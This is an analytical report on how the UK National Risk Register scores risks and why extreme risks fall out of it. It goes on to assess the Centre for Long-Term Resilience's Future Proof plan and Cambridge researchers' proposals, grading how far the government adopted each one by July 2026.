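# Think-tank and academic proposals for putting extreme risks on national risk registers

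## How national risk registers work and why extreme risks fall out of them

A national risk register is a government's published ranking of the emergencies it plans for. Each entry describes one emergency, such as a river flood, a power failure or a terrorist attack, with scores for its likelihood and impact. Officials use the ranking to decide which plans to write and which stockpiles and response teams to keep ready. Local councils, emergency services and businesses use it to check their own plans. The United Kingdom has published a register since 2008, and the current edition dates from July 2026.

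Registers work best for emergencies that recur, such as floods, storms and industrial accidents, because analysts can use records of past events to estimate how often they will happen and how much damage they will do. Rare and very large disasters leave few or no records. To address this, think tanks and university researchers in the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United States have since 2020 proposed that governments assess such disasters separately, look further ahead, and cover engineered biology and artificial intelligence. They argue that the usual way of compiling a register omits the largest risks or ranks them too low, even when everyone involved does the job well. The UK is a good place to check this claim because its government publishes much of its scoring method.

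### What counts as an extreme risk

The term "global catastrophic risk" comes from academic work on threats to human survival and means a risk of very large loss of life or value across the world. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues cite some works that set it at the deaths of 10% or more of the human population and others that set it at 10 million deaths. With some eight billion people alive, the first threshold is about eighty times the second.

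An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Avin and colleagues count the Black Death as a global catastrophe, but it was not an existential one because its survivors rebuilt. By definition, humanity does not recover from an existential catastrophe, so there are no past examples, which is a problem for any method that starts from past cases.

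Avin and colleagues use "extreme risk" to cover both, as do Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther in *Future Proof* (2021), the reform plan of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, defines the term more broadly as any high-impact event that would do widespread damage to society at global, national or regional level. A long national blackout meets the committee's definition but falls well short of the think tank's. The reform packages mostly use the narrower definition.

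### From classified assessment to public document

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), in which the government assesses the most serious risks facing the country.

The House of Lords committee, whose members had access to one of the classified versions, described how officials compiled the NSRA at the time. Each department identified risks in its own field and drafted a scenario for every one. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office unit in charge, challenged each scenario and returned it to the department, which filled in a scoring template. Scientific advisers reviewed the results and ministers signed them off. Each risk then belonged to a lead department, whose secretary of state was accountable for the plan. The secretariat acted as referee but had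 no power to audit what departments had prepared. The 2019 assessment contained about 130 risks.

Departments put risks forward for scoring, so a disaster outside every department's field may have nobody to write it up. Ord and colleagues argued that many extreme risks have no secretary of state clearly responsible for them.

The government has published varying amounts of the NSRA. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) merged similar risks into broad categories, partly for secrecy, and plotted each category at the average position of its risks, so readers could not see where the most severe scenario in a category stood. Since the *National Risk Register* (2023), the public edition has followed the structure and content of the classified NSRA, minus a small amount of sensitive material. The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

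### How the 2026 register scores a risk

The UK government's short companion to the new edition, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explains the method. The pandemic entry is a convenient example.

Officials start scoring a risk by choosing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely extremes are set aside. For a pandemic, they assume an unknown pathogen, "disease X", that causes illness in up to half the population, though they note that the true share could be higher or lower. They then score only this scenario, so the likelihood score is the chance of that scenario, not of a pandemic of any size.

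Officials estimate the likelihood of each risk over a set number of future years, called the assessment horizon. The horizon is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, on the grounds that hostile intentions and abilities change faster. The UK government explained in the 2023 edition that, for a malicious act, analysts assess what the attacker wants, what the attacker can do and how vulnerable the target is, then combine the three judgements into a single percentage.

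The percentage falls into one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and over 25%. The top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely. Disease X is in band 4, which means a 5 to 25% chance over five years.

Officials then score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) by looking at seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the score. The guide has no death tolls for the five levels. The 2020 register does, along with other indicators such as economic cost:

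| Impact level (2020) | Deaths in the UK | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| A (lowest) | about 1 to 8 | under £10 million |
| B | about 9 to 40 | £10 million to £100 million |
| C | about 41 to 200 | £100 million to £1 billion |
| D | about 201 to 1,000 | £1 billion to £10 billion |
| E (highest) | more than 1,000 | more than £10 billion |

HM Government warned readers against treating these figures as entry criteria, because a risk can reach a level on one kind of harm and fall short on another. The middle of the scale does not seem to have changed since. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the 2026 edition pairs a "moderate" rating, the third of five, with up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

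Experts inside government and panels of specialists from industry, charities, universities and local services challenge the assessments. The risks that remain are then plotted on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood against impact. Disease X has the highest impact rating and the second-highest likelihood rating.

The procedure applies to acute risks, meaning discrete events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks, the continuing problems that do damage over years, go into a separate document with its own method.

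### Where the extreme risks go

The scenario rule is the first reason extreme risks fall out of registers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every hundred new epidemics, ninety would kill 1,000 people each, nine would kill 100,000 each and one would kill 10 million. The average epidemic would then kill about 110,000 people, and the worst case would account for roughly nine-tenths of that average. An official who excludes "highly unlikely extremes" would therefore leave out most of the expected deaths. The same exclusion can leave out nearly all the expected harm from pandemics and wars, but it leaves out little of the expected harm from floods, because the worst flood is not ten thousand times worse than an ordinary one.

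The rule is sensibly meant to keep planning in proportion, since a local emergency planner can do little with a list of risks that all end in the collapse of the country. But the definition sets no probability cut-off, so outcomes with a one in ten chance and a one in a thousand chance might both count as highly unlikely, depending on who is drafting. The House of Lords committee called the scenario a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst conceivable one. Ord and colleagues complained that its unclear definition could confuse decision makers.

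A short horizon adds to the problem because it lowers the likelihood. If an event has the same chance *p* in every year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three annual chances and sorts the results into the register's bands.

| Chance per year | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
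|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% (band 4) | 23% (band 4) | 64% (band 5) | 92% (band 5) |
| 0.1% | just under 0.2% (band 1) | 0.5% (band 2) | 2.0% (band 3) | 4.9% (band 3) |
| 0.03% | 0.06% (band 1) | 0.15% (band 1) | 0.6% (band 2) | 1.5% (band 3) |

A once-in-a-thousand-years disaster is a band 2 risk over five years, the register's present horizon, and a band 3 risk over twenty. A disaster with a 0.03% chance each year, roughly once in 3,300 years, is in the lowest band over five years. It would move into band 2 with a horizon of about seven years and would still be there with a horizon of twenty. Even very pessimistic estimates give small probabilities over five years. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, from all causes together, at one in six. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.9% in any five years, which would give it a likelihood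 score of 2.

A longer horizon would help less than the table first suggests, because the order of the risks stays the same, with the 5% risk above the 0.1% risk in every column. But over fifty years the common emergencies bunch together in the top band while the rare ones move up from the bottom, so the rare ones look less negligible by comparison. A longer horizon can also move a risk over the threshold for inclusion, which in the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) was a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, or about 1 in 100,000 per year.

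The better argument for looking further ahead is that some risks grow. The formula assumes a constant annual chance, and reformers do not believe this holds for engineered pathogens or artificial intelligence. If a danger is slight today and serious in fifteen years, a five-year assessment will miss it, even though prevention may need to start now. But the further ahead analysts look, the less reliable their estimates become. The UK government justified the five-year horizon by saying that analysts could assess non-malicious risks over that period with confidence. They could not have the same confidence in a fifty-year estimate of the danger from a technology still in development.

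Another defect is that the top level of the impact scale is too broad. Each step up the 2020 scale multiplies the number of deaths by about five, until level E, which covers everything above 1,000. If the steps continued at the same rate, the loss of a tenth of the UK's population, some seven million people, would be at level 10. Instead, an accident that kills 1,500 and a plague that kills seven million both score 5. In the 2026 register, Disease X shares the top impact score with the failure of a water supply, which officials raised to catastrophic after further analysis of its effects on essential services. Lower down the grid, a nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies is in the same square as heatwaves and flooding. That placing may be fair for the particular scenario officials wrote, but it doesn't show how bad a nuclear war between other countries could become.

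These effects compound. Suppose an accident would kill 1,500 people and has a 20% chance of happening within five years, while a catastrophe would kill five million and has a 0.03% chance each year, or 0.15% over five years. Multiplying deaths by likelihood gives 300 expected deaths for the accident and 7,500 for the catastrophe, twenty-five times as many. Both are in the top row of the matrix, but the accident is in column 4 and the catastrophe is in column 1, so anyone using the matrix to set priorities would turn to the accident first.

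The UK government defends its approach by saying that it plans for consequences more than for causes. It wrote in 2023 that the NSRA is a representative sample of risks and was never meant to be complete. Mass casualties, contaminated land and broken services follow from many different emergencies, so the capabilities that deal with them should also be useful in an unlisted disaster. This argument is fairly strong for events a little larger than the ones on the register, but it weakens as the scale grows. The government's own guide accepts that the standard response to a water outage may be overwhelmed if hundreds of thousands of customers lose supply or the outage lasts for weeks, and a global catastrophe would be far larger than that. The House of Lords committee concluded that the assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks".

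### The estimate of up to 100 deaths

Covid-19 gave reformers a visible example of the method failing. In the 2017 register, the last edition before the pandemic, the Cabinet Office wrote that an emerging infectious disease could cause symptoms in several thousand people, "potentially leading to up to 100 fatalities". In the next edition, HM Government reported that 76,287 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 on the death certificate by 15 December 2020.

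The figure is appealing to cite because it is short and official, and because it was wrong by a factor of more than 700 before the pandemic's first winter was over. The House of Lords committee put it in the second paragraph of its report. Ord and colleagues used it as proof that the approach to extreme risks had failed, and blamed it for plans that focused too heavily on influenza. In June 2021 they attributed it to the "most recent" register, but the December 2020 edition had already replaced the edition it came from. The newer edition allowed for hundreds of deaths from a high-consequence infectious disease, a class that includes Ebola and SARS, and separately for "significant numbers of deaths" in a pandemic caused by a novel virus other than flu.

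The figure also looks less damning in context. Directly above it, the Cabinet Office estimated that an influenza pandemic could cause symptoms in up to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It judged this more likely than an outbreak of a new disease. The Covid-19 death toll at the end of 2020 falls within that range. Officials had foreseen a pandemic of roughly the right scale but expected influenza to cause it, and their scenario for new diseases described an outbreak that did not spread far.

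Whether the mistake mattered depends on how well a flu plan works for other diseases. The UK government later said it had expected a plan for pandemic influenza to overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily through the air. Ord and colleagues had already pointed out that the influenza strategy made no provision for a lockdown, which became one of the main responses to Covid-19.

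The 100-death figure is strong evidence of the danger in discarding a scenario's tail, because the drafters removed the version of the risk that then occurred. It has little bearing on the time horizon, since officials in 2017 knew that more than thirty new or newly recognised diseases had appeared in 25 years and hardly needed a longer view to expect another. It has no bearing on the ceiling of the impact scale. Covid-19, though terrible, also killed far less than a tenth of humanity, so applying this evidence to extreme risks requires extrapolation. If the method missed a disaster with close and recent precedents in SARS and MERS, it is unlikely to do better with one that has no precedent.

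### Grading the response

Reform packages often contain many proposals, and governments rarely respond to each one. Five grades are enough to sort the outcomes. A proposal is *adopted* if the government did what it asked, *adapted* if the government did so in an altered form, *acknowledged* if ministers said they agreed but changed nothing, *declined* if they refused, and *unanswered* if no response can be found. Suppose a think tank proposes a chief risk officer with authority over every department. A government that appoints one has adopted the proposal. A government that gives some of the duties to an existing official has adapted it, and one that agrees accountability should be clearer but changes nothing has only acknowledged it.

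The grades measure how closely a government's later actions matched a request. They don't show whether the request caused those actions, since a government can adopt the same reform because of its own reviews or pressure from others.

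## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2021 plan for managing extreme risks

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience set out its remedy for these defects in *Future Proof*, published on 2 June 2021. Its lead authors were Toby Ord, then a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran the centre. Mercer had been a policy adviser at the Department for International Development, and Dannreuther a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Eight other researchers contributed. Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett, all of the Oxford institute, worked on biosecurity. Haydn Belfield and Sam Hilton came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Hilton contributed the chapter on how the government manages risk. The other three were Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung.

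The Centre wrote its plan for the 2021 Comprehensive Spending Review, in which the Treasury would set departments' budgets. It proposed only actions that ministers could take within twelve months, gave costs where it could, and estimated that tens of millions of pounds would fund a great deal of progress. By comparison, it put the cost of Covid-19 to the UK at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. Some of its requests concerned artificial intelligence and engineered biology. The chapter on risk management addressed a more general problem, that nobody in government was responsible for making sure that plans for extreme risks existed and would work.

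### Three complaints about the national assessment

Ord and colleagues credited the UK with identifying risks reasonably well by international standards. But they listed three faults in the NSRA, which the government was reviewing at the time.

The first complaint was that officials tended to leave out future and low-probability risks. In *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, a working paper with the staffing and costs behind the chapter, Ord (2021) partly blamed too much attention to recent events. His example was volcanic ash, which officials added to the national assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011. Evidence from the 1700s had long suggested that such an eruption was highly probable, so the example supports his point about recent events better than the complaint about low-probability risks.

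They also found the reasonable worst-case scenario confusing. Hilton and Caroline Baylon, whose criticisms Ord reprinted, pointed out that officials described each risk according to what they considered reasonable to plan for. This mixes up how bad an event could be with how much preparation is worth paying for. A minister who reads the scenario as an estimate of the worst outcome will mistake a limit on planning for a limit on the danger.

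Finally, the NSRA had no robust assessment of vulnerability. Two risks can share a square on the matrix even if the country has a rehearsed plan and a full stockpile for one and neither for the other. Ord and colleagues wanted officials to rate vulnerability alongside likelihood and impact, based on the strength of existing safeguards and crisis plans, the extent to which the threat came from outside, and how fast it would develop. This may be the most useful of their ideas about assessment, because it does not require a good estimate of likelihood. Officials can find out whether the country has a plan for an attack with an engineered pathogen even if nobody can say with much confidence how likely one is in the next five years.

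### Units, a risk officer and an institute

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed managing extreme risks with the "three lines of defence", a model borrowed from business, where it is common, especially in finance. The people who run an operation manage its risks, but they don't assess their own work. A separate risk office checks how well they manage the risks, and an independent auditor checks both groups.

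In government, departments would be the first line. Ord and colleagues asked ministers to work out which department was best suited to each extreme risk, then to build a Risk Ownership Unit of two to six civil servants there. The units would belong fully to their departments, and ministers would remain accountable for the risks assigned to them. Ord proposed eight:

| Risk Ownership Unit | Proposed home | Posts | Cost per year |
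|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Department of Health and Social Care, or the new National Institute for Health Protection | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business department or environment department | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 |
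| Electrical grid | Business department or Civil Contingencies Secretariat | 2 | £182,000 |
| Extreme risks research | UK Research and Innovation, the research funding body | 3 | £248,000 |
| Extreme risk management | Civil Contingencies Secretariat or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 |
| International extreme risk management | Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | 2 | £172,000 |

The climate unit, for instance, would make sure policy accounted for a roughly 5% chance of more than six degrees of warming. The international unit would lead calls for a treaty on risks to the future of humanity.

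The units for artificial intelligence, climate and defence would be small for such large subjects. Each would have a head and two other officials, one to liaise with the central risk office and one with the rest of the department. A team that size can press colleagues to act, but it can't do much of the work itself. Ord also gave the artificial intelligence and climate units the same number of staff, although he put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence and 1 in 1,000 from climate change.

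The second line would be a Government Office of Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer, the single person accountable for how the government handles risk. The officer would have the power to assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their plans. The office would check that departmental plans were fit for purpose, lend expertise to departments that needed it, run the vulnerability assessments and carry out the independent institute's recommendations. Ord budgeted for eleven staff and a £120,000 salary for the officer, who would need to be very senior and have vocal support from politicians and the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service.

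The prime minister's support would matter a great deal because British civil servants answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament. An official who could assign a risk to a secretary of state and then demand to see the plan for it would reverse the usual order. The arrangement would probably last only as long as the prime minister supported it.

Ord proposed giving the government's Chief Risk Officer the same kind of reporting lines as a corporate one. A corporate risk officer draws authority from reporting to both the chief executive and the chair of a board committee, who is usually independent. The government's officer would report to the Cabinet Secretary and the chair of a new Oversight Committee. Ord wanted the head of the independent institute to chair that committee. This is a flaw because the institute would audit the government's management of extreme risks, while its head, as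 one of the Chief Risk Officer's two bosses, would be partly responsible for that work. Ord and colleagues allowed for a parliamentarian to chair the committee instead, which would avoid the problem.

The office's location was also unsettled. Ord thought it should ideally extend the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, but also that the officer's team should ideally be a public body outside any department. The table also lists the secretariat as a possible home for two of the first-line units. If ministers had put the office and both units there, the officials who owned a risk would have worked alongside the officials who checked them.

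The third line was a National Extreme Risks Institute, independent of the government and accountable to Parliament. Ord and colleagues gave it four main jobs: to make its own assessments of extreme risks, to test departments' plans in areas of particular concern, to point out risks that no secretary of state clearly owned, and to publish a major report alongside each NSRA and each spending review. They cited Switzerland, where an independent institute gives the government a second opinion on risk. Staff would hold security clearances so they could read classified material, and an endowment would protect the institute from budget cuts. Ord planned a team of 13, including six subject experts and a head of fundraising.

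### What the package would cost

Ord and colleagues priced the whole package at £8.3 million a year. About half of that would pay for the three lines. In Ord's breakdown, the units would cost £2.08 million, the central office £999,000 and the institute £1.02 million, and he gives the total as £4.12 million. The remaining £4.14 million is a fund for the Chief Risk Officer to start making changes. It matches the combined cost of the tasks he priced in artificial intelligence, biosecurity and defence. The largest part, £2.19 million, would go on tracking progress in artificial intelligence and hiring experts in it.

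The fund includes a red team, a group of experts who look for weaknesses in a plan by attacking it. Ord priced it at £788,000 a year for six experts and a budget for contractors. *Future Proof* requests a red team separately, at £800,000 a year, so adding that to the £8.3 million probably counts the team twice. Ord and colleagues wanted the team to run frequent exercises on scenarios such as a major cyber attack on infrastructure, the release of a virus or a long loss of the internet. They warned that a red team that did not know its subject well enough could create a false sense of security, and that experts who found a new biological vulnerability should think hard before publishing it.

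The £8.3 million covers the institute's running costs but not its endowment. At a 4% annual payout, the endowment would need to hold about £25 million to produce £1.02 million a year. The total also excludes several tasks that Ord left for the units to cost later. One was a pool of computing power for researchers, which Ord and colleagues put at £35 million a year, more than four times the price of the governance package.

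Even so, the plan costs little compared with the losses it is meant to prevent. If another disaster on the scale of Covid-19 would cost £300 billion, spending £8.3 million a year would break even if it reduced the annual chance of one by about 1 in 36,000. That is a good argument for trying, but it isn't evidence that 48 new officials and experts would reduce the chance at all. Most of the cost of preparing for a catastrophe comes from the measures such people would recommend, such as a stronger electrical grid.

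### What the plan did not ask for

Ord and colleagues wanted the review of the NSRA to give extreme risks "appropriate focus within that document", and did not ask for a separate catastrophic-risk category with its own scoring method. They objected that the NSRA, which then looked two years ahead, tended to exclude future risks, but their chapter does not specify a longer horizon. A companion briefing from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, asked for a timeline "well beyond two years", also without giving a figure.

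The working paper is no more specific. Ord gave one of the eight units the task of reforming the NSRA and referred readers to an annex for the changes. The annex's section on risk management has no proposals for the NSRA and deals only with the Treasury. It proposes a lower discount rate (the rate at which the Treasury marks down future costs and benefits), more guidance on second-order effects, and several measures for fairness between generations.

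The institute's own assessment was the closest the proposal came to treating extreme risks separately. Outsiders would have written this study of extreme risks, to be published alongside the official assessment, while the NSRA stayed a single list. Keeping a single list is defensible if the main problem is that no one checks the plans, because ministers can neglect a risk in a special category as easily as one in the ordinary list. But the scheme depends on which risks are assessed. If the assessment omits a danger, the Chief Risk Officer has no plan to check, and only the institute, the part of the scheme furthest from power, would have had the job of noticing the gap.

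The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework* (2022) went further than the 2021 plan. It proposed a horizon of 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic and existential risks and suggested that they might need a separate register. James Ginns, the centre's head of risk management policy, was warier of separate lists when he gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy on 27 March 2023. According to the transcript, *UK Resilience* (2023), he wanted the NSRA to look at least 15 years ahead, with a log of emerging risks beyond that, but feared that a register of chronic risks would end up subordinate to the main one.

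### The silo objection

Ord and colleagues raised one objection to their own plan, that the new structure might become cut off from the rest of government. They replied that without a Chief Risk Officer, no single person is responsible for risk management, so it keeps losing out to whatever is urgent. They said they wanted to fix a lack of accountability more than a lack of coordination, which the Oversight Committee would handle.

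This answers only part of the objection. A risk office could hold departments to account and still become a silo if departments came to regard extreme risks as its business. The plan's rule that the units belong to departments and that ministers keep responsibility for their risks is a better safeguard. In 2023, Ginns instead worried that the existing departments were silos, and he thought only someone with a government-wide mandate could see past them.

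Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, gave a more serious reason for caution in evidence to the UK Parliament. Departments hold the statutory powers and oversee the public bodies that do much of the work, so he argued that the government would have to work through them unless Parliament moved those powers. This is a strong argument against a central agency that takes over responsibility for risks, but a weaker one against a central office that inspects, which is most of what the centre proposed. Lord Harris of Haringey, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, described a drawback of relying on departments to the Joint Committee. A department responsible for energy, for example, may be so close to the energy companies that it overlooks problems an outsider would catch.

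For ministers who wanted less change, Ord and colleagues suggested widening the remit of the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, so that it could take on the third line. This would preserve the audit but lose the institute's expertise in extreme risks. The audit office could rebuild that expertise by hiring specialists, but the institute's other work would be harder to fit into an auditor's remit, particularly the search for dangers that no department has yet recognised as its own.

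### How far the government went

In the Integrated Review, its March 2021 statement of security and foreign policy, the government promised to publish a national resilience strategy that year. It instead published the *UK Government Resilience Framework* (UK Government, 2022) in December 2022, setting out its plans to 2030. A new government published the *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (UK Government, 2025) in July 2025 and reported on progress a year later in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Together these documents cover nearly all of the governance requests in *Future Proof*, though none is a direct reply to it. The grades below are as of July 2026.

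| Request | What the government did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A department responsible for each extreme risk | Kept lead departments for every risk in the NSRA and added joint boards for catastrophic ones | Adapted |
| Risk Ownership Units in departments | No response found | Unanswered |
| A central risk office under a Chief Risk Officer | Created a Head of Resilience and a directorate to coordinate departments | Adapted |
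| Central power to hold ministers to account for their plans | Left secretaries of state accountable for their own departments | Declined |
| An Oversight Committee with an independent chair | Set up a committee with a minister in the chair | Adapted |
| An independent institute accountable to Parliament | Refused a similar statutory body | Declined |
| Outside experts to audit plans for extreme risks | Ran a pilot for panels that advise the government | Adapted |
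| Regular vulnerability assessments | Assessed response capabilities and the people most at risk | Adapted |
| A dedicated red team | Built one in the Government Office for Science | Adapted |
| Annual reviews with performance indicators | Introduced annual reporting, with a measure of resilience still in development | Adapted |
| A legal duty on each new government to confirm a long-term strategy | No response found | Unanswered |

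Nothing in the table earns "adopted", and the "adapted" grades cover very different distances from the original request.

The UK Government promised in 2022 that every risk, "including complex and catastrophic risks", would have a clear owner by 2030. It has kept to the lead-department model. A minister defended that model in the foreword to a progress update (UK Government, 2023), arguing that it leaves responsibility with those best placed to carry it and keeps all "known risks" fully owned. This defence does not cover risks that have yet to be identified, which make up much of what the institute was supposed to find.

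The catastrophic risk boards are a more substantial change. The Cabinet Office now chairs them jointly with the lead departments, reviews each sector's plans and passes unsolved problems up to ministers. The UK Government uses "catastrophic" for crises that would affect every part of government and society, and its main worked example is a national power outage. Most extreme risks, as *Future Proof* defines them, would be far worse. The boards improve accountability for the worst emergencies already in the NSRA, but a department without its own unit still has nobody whose main job is to work on versions of the risk that go beyond the planning scenario.

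### A head of resilience in place of a risk officer

The Head of Resilience resembles a Chief Risk Officer but has less authority. Ord and colleagues had wanted someone who could assign risks and demand results, whereas the UK Government wanted the post-holder to "guide best practice, encourage adherence to standards, and set guidance". The government's later guide to departmental responsibilities, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, says the post provides leadership and coordination in partnership with the departments. This work is useful, but Ord and colleagues had said that coordination was not the main problem.

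By then the idea of a Chief Risk Officer had many supporters, including two parliamentary committees. In April 2022 the Government Actuary's Department noted several recent calls for one in *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* The Centre for Long-Term Resilience responded to the Framework within days, writing that the Head of Resilience might come to resemble a Chief Risk Officer if given a fully empowered oversight role and two reporting lines, one to the chair of the ministerial committee (ideally the prime minister) and one to the chair of an independent institute.

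Lord Harris told the Joint Committee in March 2023 that the government's new resilience director reported to two officials, the deputy national security adviser and the head of strategy in the Cabinet Office. He doubted that the director could get the directors-general of other departments, who are a rank higher, to take the subject seriously. Two reporting lines within the civil service divide the director's authority without providing the independence that Ord's arrangement gained from having one line outside it.

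Ginns told the same committee that the Framework as a whole was a step in the right direction but fell short of the fundamental change a minister had once promised. He used the example of a new pathogen to explain what was missing. Someone outside the department, with enough power to make a difference, should oversee the officials who own that risk, and independent experts who answer to Parliament should scrutinise both. Only then, he argued, could anyone be confident that the safeguards would be funded and put in place. He said that the creation of the Chief Risk Officer role and the institute "has not happened", and the three lines of defence were also missing from the Framework.

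The government filled the new post a few months later. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary who had endorsed *Future Proof*, welcomed the appointment in the House of Lords that September and said it was made in June, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Government Resilience Framework Debate* (2023). In its *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience praised a programme to clarify who owned catastrophic risks, but again asked for stronger measures: the three lines, a Chief Risk Officer and an institute, this time a statutory one.

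In 2022 the government split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat into a Resilience Directorate for long-term work and a COBR Unit, named after the government's emergency committee, for immediate crises. Ginns welcomed this part of the 2022 reform because he thought long-term planning had suffered in the past and the split gave it a chance. In 2025 the government reversed the split. The Cabinet Office said the new COBR Directorate brings the two together and supports "a pivot to practical delivery".

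One argument for the merger came from Lord Harris, who had warned the Joint Committee that two separate units might not learn from each other and would be no stronger without extra staff. But the merger recreates the conditions in which urgent work pushes out everything else. The Cabinet Office says that between the summers of 2025 and 2026 the government's crisis structures dealt with terrorist attacks, three severe winter storms, record June heat, a war in the Middle East and a hantavirus outbreak that left more than 20 British nationals needing evacuation. Long-term planning may well have continued, but it no longer has its own directorate. The government has begun to introduce Chief Resilience Officers, but only in five areas of England, as a trial in local emergency planning.

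### Panels in place of an institute

Of the plan's proposals, the UK Government most clearly rejected the institute, although it was responding to the public inquiry into Covid-19 and not to the plan itself. The inquiry had recommended an independent statutory body to assess the country's preparedness for the largest emergencies. In 2025 the government agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny and that groupthink was a danger, but it insisted that ministers must stay responsible for preparations and "can not outsource this role to an external body".

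This does not answer *Future Proof*, because Ord and colleagues never proposed to move responsibility for the plans. Their institute would have assessed, tested and recommended, while ministers continued to make the decisions. The Climate Change Committee, which the centre often cites as a model, likewise advises and reports to Parliament without running climate policy.

Instead of creating a new body, the UK Government told the UK Resilience Academy, its training centre for emergency planners, to convene several expert panels a year. Each panel has a chair from outside government, reads the plans for one very large emergency, interviews the officials responsible and makes recommendations. This is close to the audit that Ord and colleagues wanted, but the panels send their recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the lead department, whereas the institute would have answered to Parliament.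 The panels also take their subjects from the NSRA, so they are not asked to look for risks that it omits. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme by July 2026.

The UK Government now describes its checks in terms similar to Ginns's. It says it follows the industry standard of three tiers: departments check themselves, the Cabinet Office checks departments, and internal auditors provide the third check. It claims to meet the first two tiers and to have begun on the third. This is a real improvement on the 2022 Framework, but the third tier is now an internal audit, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted a third line mainly because it would be outside the government.

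### Vulnerability and red teams

Ord and colleagues asked for vulnerability assessments to show how weak the country's defences were against each risk. In 2022 the UK Government committed to taking better account of "impacts and vulnerabilities", which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said it had not explained. By 2025 officials were using "vulnerability" mainly to refer to people, and the government had built a Risk Vulnerability Tool to find areas where many residents would need extra help in an emergency. The tool is worthwhile, but it does not assess the country's defences against each risk.

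The Cabinet Office still asks the original question in its National Capabilities Assessment, an internal exercise that examines 23 response capabilities. This is probably the closest thing to what the group asked for. However, it measures readiness against reasonable worst-case scenarios, so a capability can pass even if it would collapse under something ten times worse. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the NSRA's method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and will apply the results from 2027.

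Of the proposals in *Future Proof*, the red team came closest to being adopted. The UK Government announced a dedicated team in the Government Office for Science, and by July 2026 the team had challenged the capabilities assessment across all 23 areas. *Future Proof* deserves only modest credit, since the Integrated Review had made red-teaming a priority for reform three months earlier. The team's work so far has also been to criticise an assessment of capabilities, whereas *Future Proof* proposed experts who would run frequent exercises and pass the lessons to a body with the power to act on them.

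## The Cambridge existential-risk researchers' submissions

Sam Hilton contributed the risk-management chapter of *Future Proof*. He and Caroline Baylon had set out most of its argument about seven months earlier in *Risk management in the UK* (2020), a paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The centre studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and its researchers have since sent evidence to the Cabinet Office and two House of Lords inquiries. Hilton and Baylon wanted officials to improve the national risk assessment, but their colleagues doubted that a list of hazards was the right way to think about extreme risks.

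### Repairing the national assessment

Hilton and Baylon drew on interviews, most held before Covid-19, with a dozen current and former civil servants, and compared British practice with that of other governments and private companies. In February 2021, Hilton restated and extended this work for the House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*.

The civil servants thought that the 2017 estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new disease had been justifiable on the evidence then available. Hilton disagreed. In 2016 the World Economic Forum had described a SARS-like disease that could kill tens of millions, and academic risk experts surveyed in 2008 had ranked emerging diseases among the largest threats. These sources support Hilton and Baylon's request for more outside experts and for an independent body with a mandate to review the whole NSRA. They are a better argument than the bad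 forecast itself because they show that people outside government had already published what the assessment lacked.

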